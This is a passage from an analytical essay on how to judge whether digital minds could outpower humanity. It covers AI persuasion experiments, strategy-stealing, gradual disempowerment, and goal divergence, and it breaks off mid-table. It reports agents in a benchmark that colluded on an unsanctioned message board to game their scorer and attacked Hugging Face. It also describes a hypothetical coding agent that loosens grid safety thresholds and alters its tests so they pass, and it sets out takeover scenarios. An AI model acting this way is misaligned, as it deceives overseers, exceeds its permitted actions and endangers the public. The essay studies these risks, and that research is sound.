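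Societies could change the rules before this happened. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, we would probably limit how many each person could have, so similar limits on digital minds need not be unfair. A government could require anyone who makes a new mind to set aside enough money to support it. It could also make copies share their creator's vote, so that a mind and its nine copies would have one vote between them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, similarly suggest that closely related copies might share rights, for example to intellectual property, so that a thousand copies would have a single claim to a patent.

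*Propositions* also suggests that we might owe early AIs compensation. AIs with good goals might deserve it for the benefits they bring, and those with bad goals for the restrictions people placed on them for safety. Bostrom and Shulman suggest paying it once strict safety measures are no longer necessary, which would keep resources away from such AIs while they are most dangerous. They offer these ideas very tentatively.

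Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. They think this could still be very good for humans because digital minds would make the world much richer. Total resources would have to grow by a factor of 10,000 for humans to have as much as they do today. Shulman and Bostrom think even greater growth is possible, but that making sure the digital minds keep the agreement is a harder problem. One of their suggestions is to create mostly minds that want to uphold it.

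An estimate of optimization power should count a mind's moral claim to resources only to the extent that people are likely to honor it. That may depend on whether they believe that the mind is conscious, even if they are wrong, so a mind that feels nothing may get a great deal by convincing people that it suffers. The 900 million basic incomes would add to the power behind a particular goal only if the minds that received them shared that goal.

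### Human allies

A digital mind that owns nothing can still get things done if people help it, so an assessor needs to know how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

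The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world debating champions, and the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The last column gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
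| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | At least semifinalists at a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Two further four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

AI systems changed agreement by about 13 points. They beat the random laypeople by 8.2 points and the elite debaters by 4.6. The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still did 4.1 points better than the coached debaters in the same experiment. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

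The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This fits earlier research that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews, in which the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener. However, studies disagree about how much tailoring helps.

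The size of the AI's advantage may therefore depend on the situation. It might be smaller in a meeting, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. It might also be smaller when opponents can use AI themselves, which the experimenters prevented by disabling copy and paste. If both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive AIs, persuasion may give neither an advantage.

#### From persuasion to money

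The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a canvasser.

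At that rate, a million conversations would raise about £213,000 more than a million unrelated chats. But the AI would have to find a million people willing to talk to it for about ten minutes each. The participants were also giving away money they had just received, and giving it to a well-known charity, not to the AI. People might be less generous if an AI asked for money to buy hardware for itself.

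#### Why persuading someone once doesn't make them an ally

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than those who had talked to a canvasser or to neither.

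An ally has to keep helping when doing so requires sacrifice and when other people argue against it. Participants gave up nothing by changing a rating, and the most anyone could lose in the donation experiment was £1. Nobody had to risk a job, keep a secret or act against a friend. An employee who agrees to help an AI hide its purchases may change her mind after talking to her family, or after learning that some of its 37 claims were false. Repeated conversations might keep her loyal, but the researchers did not test this. They also studied conversations between strangers, so we can't tell how well their results apply to an assistant that someone has used for years.

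For some purposes, though, the AI needs help only once. Someone who rents a server for it or gives it a password may regret it a week later, when it is too late. An assessor estimating how much help an AI could get from people should therefore separate favors that are hard to undo from support that has to continue. The results right after the conversation are more relevant to such favors, and the results months later are more relevant to continuing support.

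### Digital allies

Other digital minds could be more reliable allies than people. Sotala contrasts them with the groups that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Public goods benefit everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to pay for them. In a large group of self-interested people, each person's contribution makes almost no difference to whether they get the benefit, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the work to others.

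Suppose each of 1,000 people can spend $10 on a project, and every $10 produces $20 of benefits that the whole group shares equally. If everyone contributes, each gets $20 back and is $10 better off. But each person gets back only 2 cents from their own $10. Whatever the others do, a selfish member is $9.98 better off by not paying, so a group of selfish members gets nothing.

Small groups and groups with one large member have less of this problem. If lobbying for a law costs $1 million and brings an industry $5 million, a company with 40 percent of the industry gains $2 million, so it will pay the full cost itself. A company with 1 percent gains only $50,000, so it waits for the large one to act.

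Sotala argues that people could build digital minds without any self-interest. If many copies of such a mind shared a goal, each could make sacrifices for the others, and the group would not need contracts, supervisors or courts to prevent cheating. For example, a copy that cared only about the group's total would spend $10 to gain the group $20. Uploads might cooperate similarly if they did not mind being deleted as long as other copies of them survived.

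To predict whether copies of an AI will cooperate, an assessor has to know whether they want the same outcome, because even identical copies may not. Two copies of a selfish person would each want the money for themselves. Similarly, two copies of an AI might each want to pass their own test. They have the same program and describe their goals in the same words, but "my test" refers to a different test for each of them.

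#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, copies of AI models cooperated during a test in which each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board within five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

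Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway and hoped to learn how it worked from data at Hugging Face. METR used AI to analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or private records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

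The agents divided up the work. One sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents invented signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. METR concluded that the agents together reached some milestones that even a long-running agent working alone probably would not have reached.

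Olson's argument suggests that the agents would free-ride, since the scorer graded each one separately and any agent could read what the others had found. METR did not notice any free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. One agent called setting up such an experiment "altruistic", because the agent itself would end before the results came in.

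#### Other explanations for the cooperation

This is some evidence for Sotala's claim, but there are other explanations. Agents seeking volunteers for risky experiments often looked for those with little computing budget left. Many volunteers also thought they had already ruined their chances of passing. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and its sacrifice raises the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes to gain 3 for the group, so even slight concern for the others would be enough to explain the sacrifice. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing would give up 45 times as much for the same gain.

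Some agents did weigh their own interests. One proposed and prepared a risky experiment, then removed it shortly before finishing because it might have caused the agent to fail. Another promised to take part in an experiment, tried to delay by two hours, and appears to have gone ahead after a third agent pressured it. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to sacrifice its run, although it already thought its chances were poor.

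Training may also explain part of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. If so, cooperation could depend on the particular training and might not appear in every group of copies.

METR also studied only agents that had used the board, so agents that found it and ignored it, or never looked for it, could not be counted as free-riders. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent on the board that refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. But refusals seem to have been rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 percent joined.

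The cooperation was also far from perfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Others complained that someone had overwritten their work or ignored a request to wait. Some agents confidently predicted events that did not happen, and other agents changed their plans as a result. None of this was due to selfishness. Agents that share a goal can still get in each other's way if they don't know what the others are doing.

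Sotala expected copies to misunderstand each other less than people do because they have similar concepts. METR found some support for this, since agents often seemed to understand messages that contained too little context for an outsider. But similar minds can also make the same mistake. The agents had worked out early how to produce correct answers, but did not trust them because they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. Hundreds of agents spent days on this problem, although OpenAI had not set up such a check and, according to METR, they could have passed by submitting the answers.

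#### How good the evidence is

Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it often made mistakes and uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it described, and they warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. They could not run the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without the report saying so. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the account of why agents sent them.

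A controlled experiment could separate the possible explanations. Researchers could give agents a choice between their own score and the group's, and vary each agent's chance of succeeding alone, whether its partners are copies of the same model, and whether it has been trained to collaborate. If agents that were likely to succeed alone still sacrificed their own score for the group, and did so more for copies than for other models, that would be much stronger evidence for Sotala's claim.

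### Computing hardware

A digital mind may run on a large data center without controlling what the data center does. A chatbot that answers millions of questions uses many chips, but it can't put them to another use if it can only write replies. An agent that can start programs has more control. An assessor should find out which machines the mind can start programs on, how much it can run before reaching a limit, and whether anyone checks what the programs do.

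A digital mind that had bought, rented or broken into hardware could run copies of itself there only if it also had the files that contain its program. The company that built the mind may keep those files where the mind can't reach them. The mind could then use the extra hardware only for other work, such as searching for information.

The agents in the July incident did not need to buy anything at first, because OpenAI had given them computing time for the benchmark and they used much of it on the message board's projects. Even if each agent can divert only a small share of its computing time, the total may be large when there are many agents. For example, if each of the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at any time in August 2026 could divert 5 percent unnoticed, that would equal 1,500 agents working full time.

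Diverted hardware is also easy to lose. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. Seven hundred people in a conspiracy would be much harder to stop all at once, because no single company can switch them off. A group of digital minds that rented hardware from many providers under different names would also be harder to stop. To judge how secure a mind's access to hardware is, an assessor should count how many separate companies would have to act to shut it down completely, and estimate how long they would take to agree to do so.

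## Comparing digital minds with humanity as a whole

Even with an accurate list of what digital minds control, we still can't tell whether they have "more optimization power than humanity". Sotala gives no scale for comparing the two, and bits can't serve as one because each side's score depends on its own preference ordering. Suppose an AI wants a disk to contain a particular string of 100 digits, and people want to eradicate a disease that had one chance in a thousand of dying out by itself. If both succeed, the AI scores 332 bits and the people score about 10. This doesn't make the AI 33 times as powerful, and we can't infer from the scores who would win a conflict between them.

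Humanity may not even have a preference ordering. Imagine three countries choosing between a ban on advanced AI, a treaty that regulates it, and no rules:

| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Treaty | No rules |
| B | Treaty | No rules | Ban |
| C | No rules | Ban | Treaty |

Suppose two of three people prefer a ban to a treaty, two prefer a treaty to no rules, and two prefer no rules to a ban. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else, so we can't say how well the majority got what it wanted. Even people who agree may fail to act together, because each would rather leave the burden to someone else. Humanity's total resources are therefore a poor guide to what it would use against a particular AI.

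### The contest test

We can compare two agents, A and B, without a common scale by imagining a contest in which they have incompatible goals in the same world. If A reliably gets its way, A has more optimization power than B in that contest. For example, Claudius's goal was to make a profit from Anthropic's office shop, so the employees who talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss won their contest with it.

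The winner may depend on the arena, meaning the setting and rules of the contest. An AI that can break into almost any computer might defeat a bank whose accounts are all online, but be unable to take a field from a village that has no computers. The bank might get the field by buying the village's debts. In that case the AI beats the bank, the bank beats the village, and the village beats the AI. No set of scores can represent these results, because each agent would need a higher score than the one it beats, so the AI would need a higher score than itself.

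Averaging the agents' results across many arenas would give a single ranking, but the ranking would depend on the weight given to each arena. Suppose an AI wins 90 percent of contests over software and 20 percent of contests over physical things. If both kinds count equally, it wins 55 percent on average and ranks above its opponents. If software counts for a quarter, it wins 37.5 percent and ranks below them.

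Sotala's claim involves only one comparison, between digital minds and humanity, so it isn't refuted by a case with three agents where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the result of the comparison can depend on who fights on each side. Digital minds that could defeat any single country might lose to an alliance of countries, or to people with AI systems that still work for them.

The test applies only to goals that conflict. It also can't serve as a warning, since we would learn the result of a contest for control of the world only after it was over. An assessor therefore has to rely on smaller contests and on arguments about how resources turn into influence.

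### Strategy-stealing

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls one such argument the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

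Christiano assumes that humans with a given share of the world's resources can copy whatever an AI would do with that share. If an AI with 1 percent of the resources has a good way to gain influence over the future, people with the other 99 percent can use the same method and keep about 99 percent of the influence. Under this assumption, an AI with different goals would be dangerous only if it got a large share of the resources.

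People can't copy a strategy that is beyond their own abilities, so they would need AI helpers as capable as the AI they were competing with. Whether they could have them depends on whether AI can serve human goals as effectively as other goals. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* proposes a way to measure this. It compares an AI with an imaginary agent that picks at random from some top fraction of all possible policies (complete rules for how to act). If the AI does as well as an agent that picks from the best 1/1,024, it scores 10 bits. A method of building AI is compatible with strategy stealing if the score hardly changes when the builders give the AI a different goal.

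Suppose a training method gives a food seller's AI 30 bits of optimization power toward selling more food, but gives a health agency's AI only 10 bits toward keeping customers healthy, because sales figures arrive daily and health effects take decades. The seller's AI would then pick from a fraction of policies about a million times smaller than the fraction the agency's AI picks from. Comparing bits across different goals is risky, but both scores here use the same set of policies and the same baseline.

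Even with equally good helpers, people might fail to keep their share of influence for several reasons:

- **They care less about the distant future.** If people save only a tenth of their 99 percent for it, while an AI saves its whole 1 percent, the AI starts with about 9 percent of the savings. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage.
- **They may choose bad strategies.** An AI that obeys a person's detailed business plan will do worse than one that is free to find a better plan. Christiano's answer is that the person should ask for something broader, such as money and continued control of it. But if the person has to understand each step before approving it, the AI still can't use the most complicated strategies.
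- **They may give their resources away.** Some people might hand their money to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.
- **Some strategies work in only one direction.** An AI could release a disease that kills people, and people could not respond with a disease that kills software. They could cut off its electricity, but they need electricity too.

### How a small share can grow

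If strategy-stealing fails, an AI's resources may grow faster than everyone else's. Suppose a group of digital minds has 1 percent of the world's resources and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. If the world starts with 100 units, the group has 1 × 1.3ᵗ units after t years and the rest has 99 × 1.03ᵗ. They are equal when:

t = ln(99) / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 19.7 years.

After 20 years the group has 190 units and the rest has 179. Changing the assumptions gives:

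| Group's starting share | Group's growth | Growth of the rest | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 30% | 3% | 40 |
| 1% | 100% | 3% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 3% | 70 |
| 1% | 30% | 20% | 57 |

Starting with a hundredth as much delays parity by only 20 years, while growing at 10 percent instead of 30 delays it by 50. The last row represents people who copy most, but not all, of what the group does. Even this partial strategy-stealing would give them almost three times as long to respond.

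A bottleneck can prevent parity altogether. Suppose the group grows by 30 percent a year for 15 years, then runs short of electricity and can grow only as fast as the supply, by 3 percent a year. By then it has 51 units and the rest has 154. Both now grow at the same rate, so the group keeps a quarter of the total indefinitely.

Nothing special happens at parity, though. If the other 99 units belong to ten equal blocs that don't help each other, the group overtakes each of them after about ten years, when it has only a tenth or so of the world's resources. But people would have plenty of warning. By year 20 the world economy would be growing by about 17 percent a year, and governments could tax the group or restrict its access to land and power, which the calculation assumes they don't do.

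### Hanson on dispersed power

Hanson doubts that a small group could keep growing so much faster than everyone else. In a 2008 debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that plans to keep using its tools to make better ones, without sharing the results, until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

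The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who realized in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated both, along with video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. But the team did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that even seeing a modern computer would not have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

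Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Information leaks reduce the lead because others can copy the leader. If a leader improves by 30 percent a year and its rivals are always six months behind, it is never more than 14 percent better. If they are three years behind, it is 2.2 times as good. Competitors that buy parts from one another also share some of their gains. Hanson thought the inventions of farming and industry led to smaller inequalities than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily.

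Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered but thought AI might differ from Engelbart's tools in how quickly a competitor could use what it produced to make its next improvement. He believed this feedback helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also pointed out that some resources are exclusive. Many companies can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate advantages more easily than human teams do.

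Engelbart's team is weak evidence about minds that can improve themselves, because it is a single example and its members' brains stayed the same while their tools improved. Hanson's points about copying and trade are stronger, since they apply to any company that needs suppliers and can't keep secrets. But they are only reasons to doubt that one mind or company will pull far ahead. Even if power stays spread across thousands of competing firms, it could pass from the people in those firms to the digital minds that run them. Hanson himself estimates that copyable workers could dominate much of the economy, which would be a similar outcome.

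### Organizations as superhuman agents

Bach objected that AGI would merely strengthen organizations that are already more powerful than any individual. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* considers a later version of the objection, in which corporations can outperform individuals at many cognitive tasks and pursue profit rather than the goals of humanity. If corporations have not brought disaster, one might expect people to manage AGI too.

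Organizations win many contests against individuals, but they gain less from additional people than their size suggests. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees for a plan and always recognizes the best one. It gets a plan that a single employee would match about once in a thousand attempts, a gain of about 10 bits. Asking a million people would add only another 10 bits. In practice, a company may not recognize the best plan. Sotala notes that procedures such as peer review can correct individual biases, but that groups also have their own, such as groupthink, in which members suppress doubts to preserve agreement.

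Bach's distinction between quantitative and qualitative change also matters less than it seems to. In the growth example, one group ends up with most of the resources only because it grows faster than the rest of the world. Sotala's condition requires digital minds to have more optimization power, but not a new kind of it.

The history of organizations is a reason for optimism only if whatever has kept them in check would also restrain digital minds. Customers and the law might still limit a company staffed by digital minds, but it would have no human employees who might refuse an order.

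### Winning through local allies

An agent does not necessarily need more resources than everyone else combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and by 1521 his side had captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* treats this as a possible precedent for an AI takeover, along with Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire and the Portuguese capture of Indian Ocean ports under Afonso de Albuquerque.

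Roughly 98 percent of Cortés's army was native. The Aztecs ruled many cities by demanding tribute while leaving local rulers in place, and some of these cities, along with old enemies such as Tlaxcala, had reasons to want the empire gone. In pursuing their own aims, they also helped Cortés achieve his. Soon after the victory, he used native armies against neighboring peoples. A digital mind might similarly gain power by helping one company or country defeat another, without facing humanity as a united opponent.

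The post's author says he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. Much of the written evidence comes from the victors. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an essay in an undergraduate history journal, warns that Spanish accounts presented exploitation as a just war and belittled the native population. Such accounts may exaggerate the Spaniards' cleverness and understate what their allies did. Smallpox also killed many of the defenders, and historians gave disease little weight until the 1960s. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, but it makes Mexico a less clear example of a small force winning through strategy.

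We also can't learn from three successes how often small expeditions failed. And it would be circular to infer from Cortés's victory that he had more optimization power than the Aztecs and then use that to explain why he won. To predict the result in 1519, an observer would have had to know which cities were ready to change sides. For a digital mind, we would need to know which people would benefit from helping it against other people, and whether they could stop it afterward.

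### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Bostrom's threshold for a takeover is a decisive strategic advantage, which Sotala quotes as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an advantage is sufficient depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from existing and future attacks. An AI that destroyed human civilization and perished with it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

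An AI has a major strategic advantage, Sotala's lower threshold, if it can pose a catastrophic risk, which he defines as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. It could reach this threshold with what Sotala calls a crucial capability, such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, even if it were mediocre at everything else. How much skill it would need depends on the defenses it faces. A virus that could kill ten million people in a world without vaccines might kill far fewer in a world that can produce a vaccine within a week. Superhuman intelligence may not be necessary, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

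An AI might attack before it has a decisive strategic advantage because it fears a rival. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 percent chance after another year of preparation. If there is a 15 percent chance that no rival will move first, waiting gives it a 9 percent chance of success (0.15 × 0.60), so it does better to act now. The attack would probably fail, but it could kill millions of people. Sotala adds that the resulting turmoil could make it harder for governments to coordinate against the next dangerous AI.

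Rivalry between AIs, which is more likely if Hanson is right, could therefore reduce the risk of world domination while increasing the risk of a smaller catastrophe. An assessor who asks only whether an AI could defeat all of humanity would overlook the second risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

Digital minds might also gain power without attacking. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes AIs making up a growing part of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to develop more of them and give them control. The control need not be official. In one of Sotala's later scenarios, a company treats an AI only as an adviser, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

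*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such a process could permanently end human influence even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI sought power. Its starting point is that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies have to pay workers and make things that people want to buy. Governments that depend on workers' taxes have a reason to keep citizens productive and reasonably content.

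If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, these incentives would weaken. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that did not. Workers would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change. People could try to stop it through politics, but companies that profited from AI could spend some of that money on lobbying and persuasion. States that taxed those companies instead of workers would also have less reason to listen to voters.

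Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 to workers, then grows to 1,000 units while workers' share falls to 6 percent. Workers still earn 60 units and can buy as much as before, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy, so their disempowerment is relative. Now suppose they spend 30 of those units on food, housing and energy, and AI-run companies bid up the prices of land and power until the same necessities cost 90. Unless workers had other income, they could no longer afford them, and their disempowerment would be absolute.

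Income from shares or government payments could prevent absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think this income might keep people prosperous for some time, which could hide their loss of influence. They also think that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent that loss. Every company's AI could pursue that company's profits as intended while the economy as a whole moved further from what people want. It would then be hard to say which agent had defeated humanity, and the contest test might never show a defeat, because at each step people would choose to hand over a little more control.

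The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these openly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a third of their work, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power. The argument also requires governments to miss or ignore changes that take years. Labor's share of income is easy to measure, and it has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century. If it fell for years while GDP kept rising, that would be an early sign of relative disempowerment, unless people were replacing the lost wages with income from assets they controlled.

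## Judging how far goals differ and what the difference costs

Digital minds could direct most of the world's economy without harming people if they used it for things people want. The danger Sotala describes comes from combining that power with goal divergence, which is the degree to which the minds rank highly the outcomes that humans rank low. An assessor has to estimate both how large the divergence is and how much harm it would do, because a divergence that is harmless in a weak agent can be disastrous in a strong one.

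### The case that goals could be alien

In 2012 Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). The main argument for it is that planning works much the same way whatever the goal is. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's score, the program looks for moves that lose instead of moves that win. It needs as much skill as before if its opponent is also trying to lose.

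Some philosophers object that a mind that understood enough would recognize moral truths and act on them. Defenders of the thesis reply that a mind can understand a moral truth without caring about it, much as a con artist may know why fraud is wrong and still commit it. The thesis implies only that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. It doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build one.

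Sotala goes further with a claim about proportions, that only a narrow range of goals would have results people favor. Muehlhauser and Helm support this claim with a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful "Golem Genie" says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it.

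The genie has two important properties. It can reshape the world by methods that nobody expects, and it follows its principles literally, without common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm consider what such an optimizer might do with several well-known theories:

| Principle | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasant experience |
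| Maximize human pleasure, as neuroscience describes it | Alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground gives them the greatest pleasure |
| Minimize human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Change people so that they want only things that are easy to provide |
| Never harm a human | No permitted action, if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone |

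The genie would be inclined to change people's desires because one person's desires can contradict each other, so that no world could satisfy them all, and because different people's desires conflict. Muehlhauser and Helm think it more promising to aim at ideal preferences, roughly what people would want if they were better informed and had thought it over.

The examples are good evidence that a one-sentence moral theory makes a poor goal for an unstoppable optimizer. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because the genie in them takes requests literally and nobody can correct it. Today's language models don't take requests this literally, and one would probably suggest a doctor if you asked it how to end your grandmother's suffering.

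### From rare good goals to a bad trained one

Even if only one possible goal in a billion would satisfy people, we could not infer from that how likely training is to produce a bad goal, because training does not pick goals at random. Only a tiny fraction of all strings of letters are English sentences, yet language models write English sentences almost every time.

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar objection to counting arguments. Of the possible neural networks that fit their training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. If we judged by counting networks, we would expect trained networks to almost always fail on new examples, but they usually do well.

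The objection refutes the simple counting argument, but a narrower version still holds. Training selects for behavior, and different goals can lead to the same behavior in every situation that came up in training. An AI that wants to help customers and an AI that wants high ratings from customers may give identical answers until the second finds a way to fake the ratings. We therefore need to know which goals fit the training and how likely training is to produce each one, and we can't learn either from the number of possible goals.

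Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the question in terms of information. They study goals that judge only outcomes, and ask how many bits about human preferences a goal must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that expertly pursues a random goal may rearrange the world into something we wouldn't recognize. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. Their lower bound is:

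bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single outcome that is easiest to attain. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal plus an allowance for how much that value varies. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

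Dividing by p can make the requirement much larger. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to rank enough good ones that at least one is likely to be available. If p is one in a billion, the goal needs 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Many language models are larger than that, but Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far greater. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

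The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An agent that learned that poisoning one city is bad would still not know whether poisoning another is bad. Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and consider a version in which the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that this would hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

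That may be true of narrow groups of outcomes, but not of broad ones. Suppose nobody is poisoned in any of a billion outcomes, and each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. At least one of them is then almost certain to be possible, so an agent that understood the whole group would not need a long list. The theorem is therefore a good reason to worry about an AI that generalizes badly from what people taught it. We have to test real systems to find out how well they generalize.

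### Why the same error costs more in a stronger agent

Marklund and colleagues also describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. A weak agent can't do much damage, because people reject its changes. A more capable one fixes real faults, which is what the utility wanted. An even more capable one notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score has the same flaw in all three cases, but only the strongest agent can exploit it well enough to risk a catastrophic blackout.

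*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically how leaving something people value out of a goal can lead to the destruction of what was left out. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but resources are too limited for all of them to increase forever. A robot pursues a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and it raises its score on the proxy until it can do no better. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because if one were higher, the robot could still reduce it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

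Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The robot's proxy includes only revenue and quality. If we choose a starting point with high diversity and well-being, and assume that no attribute can fall below zero, we get:

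| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
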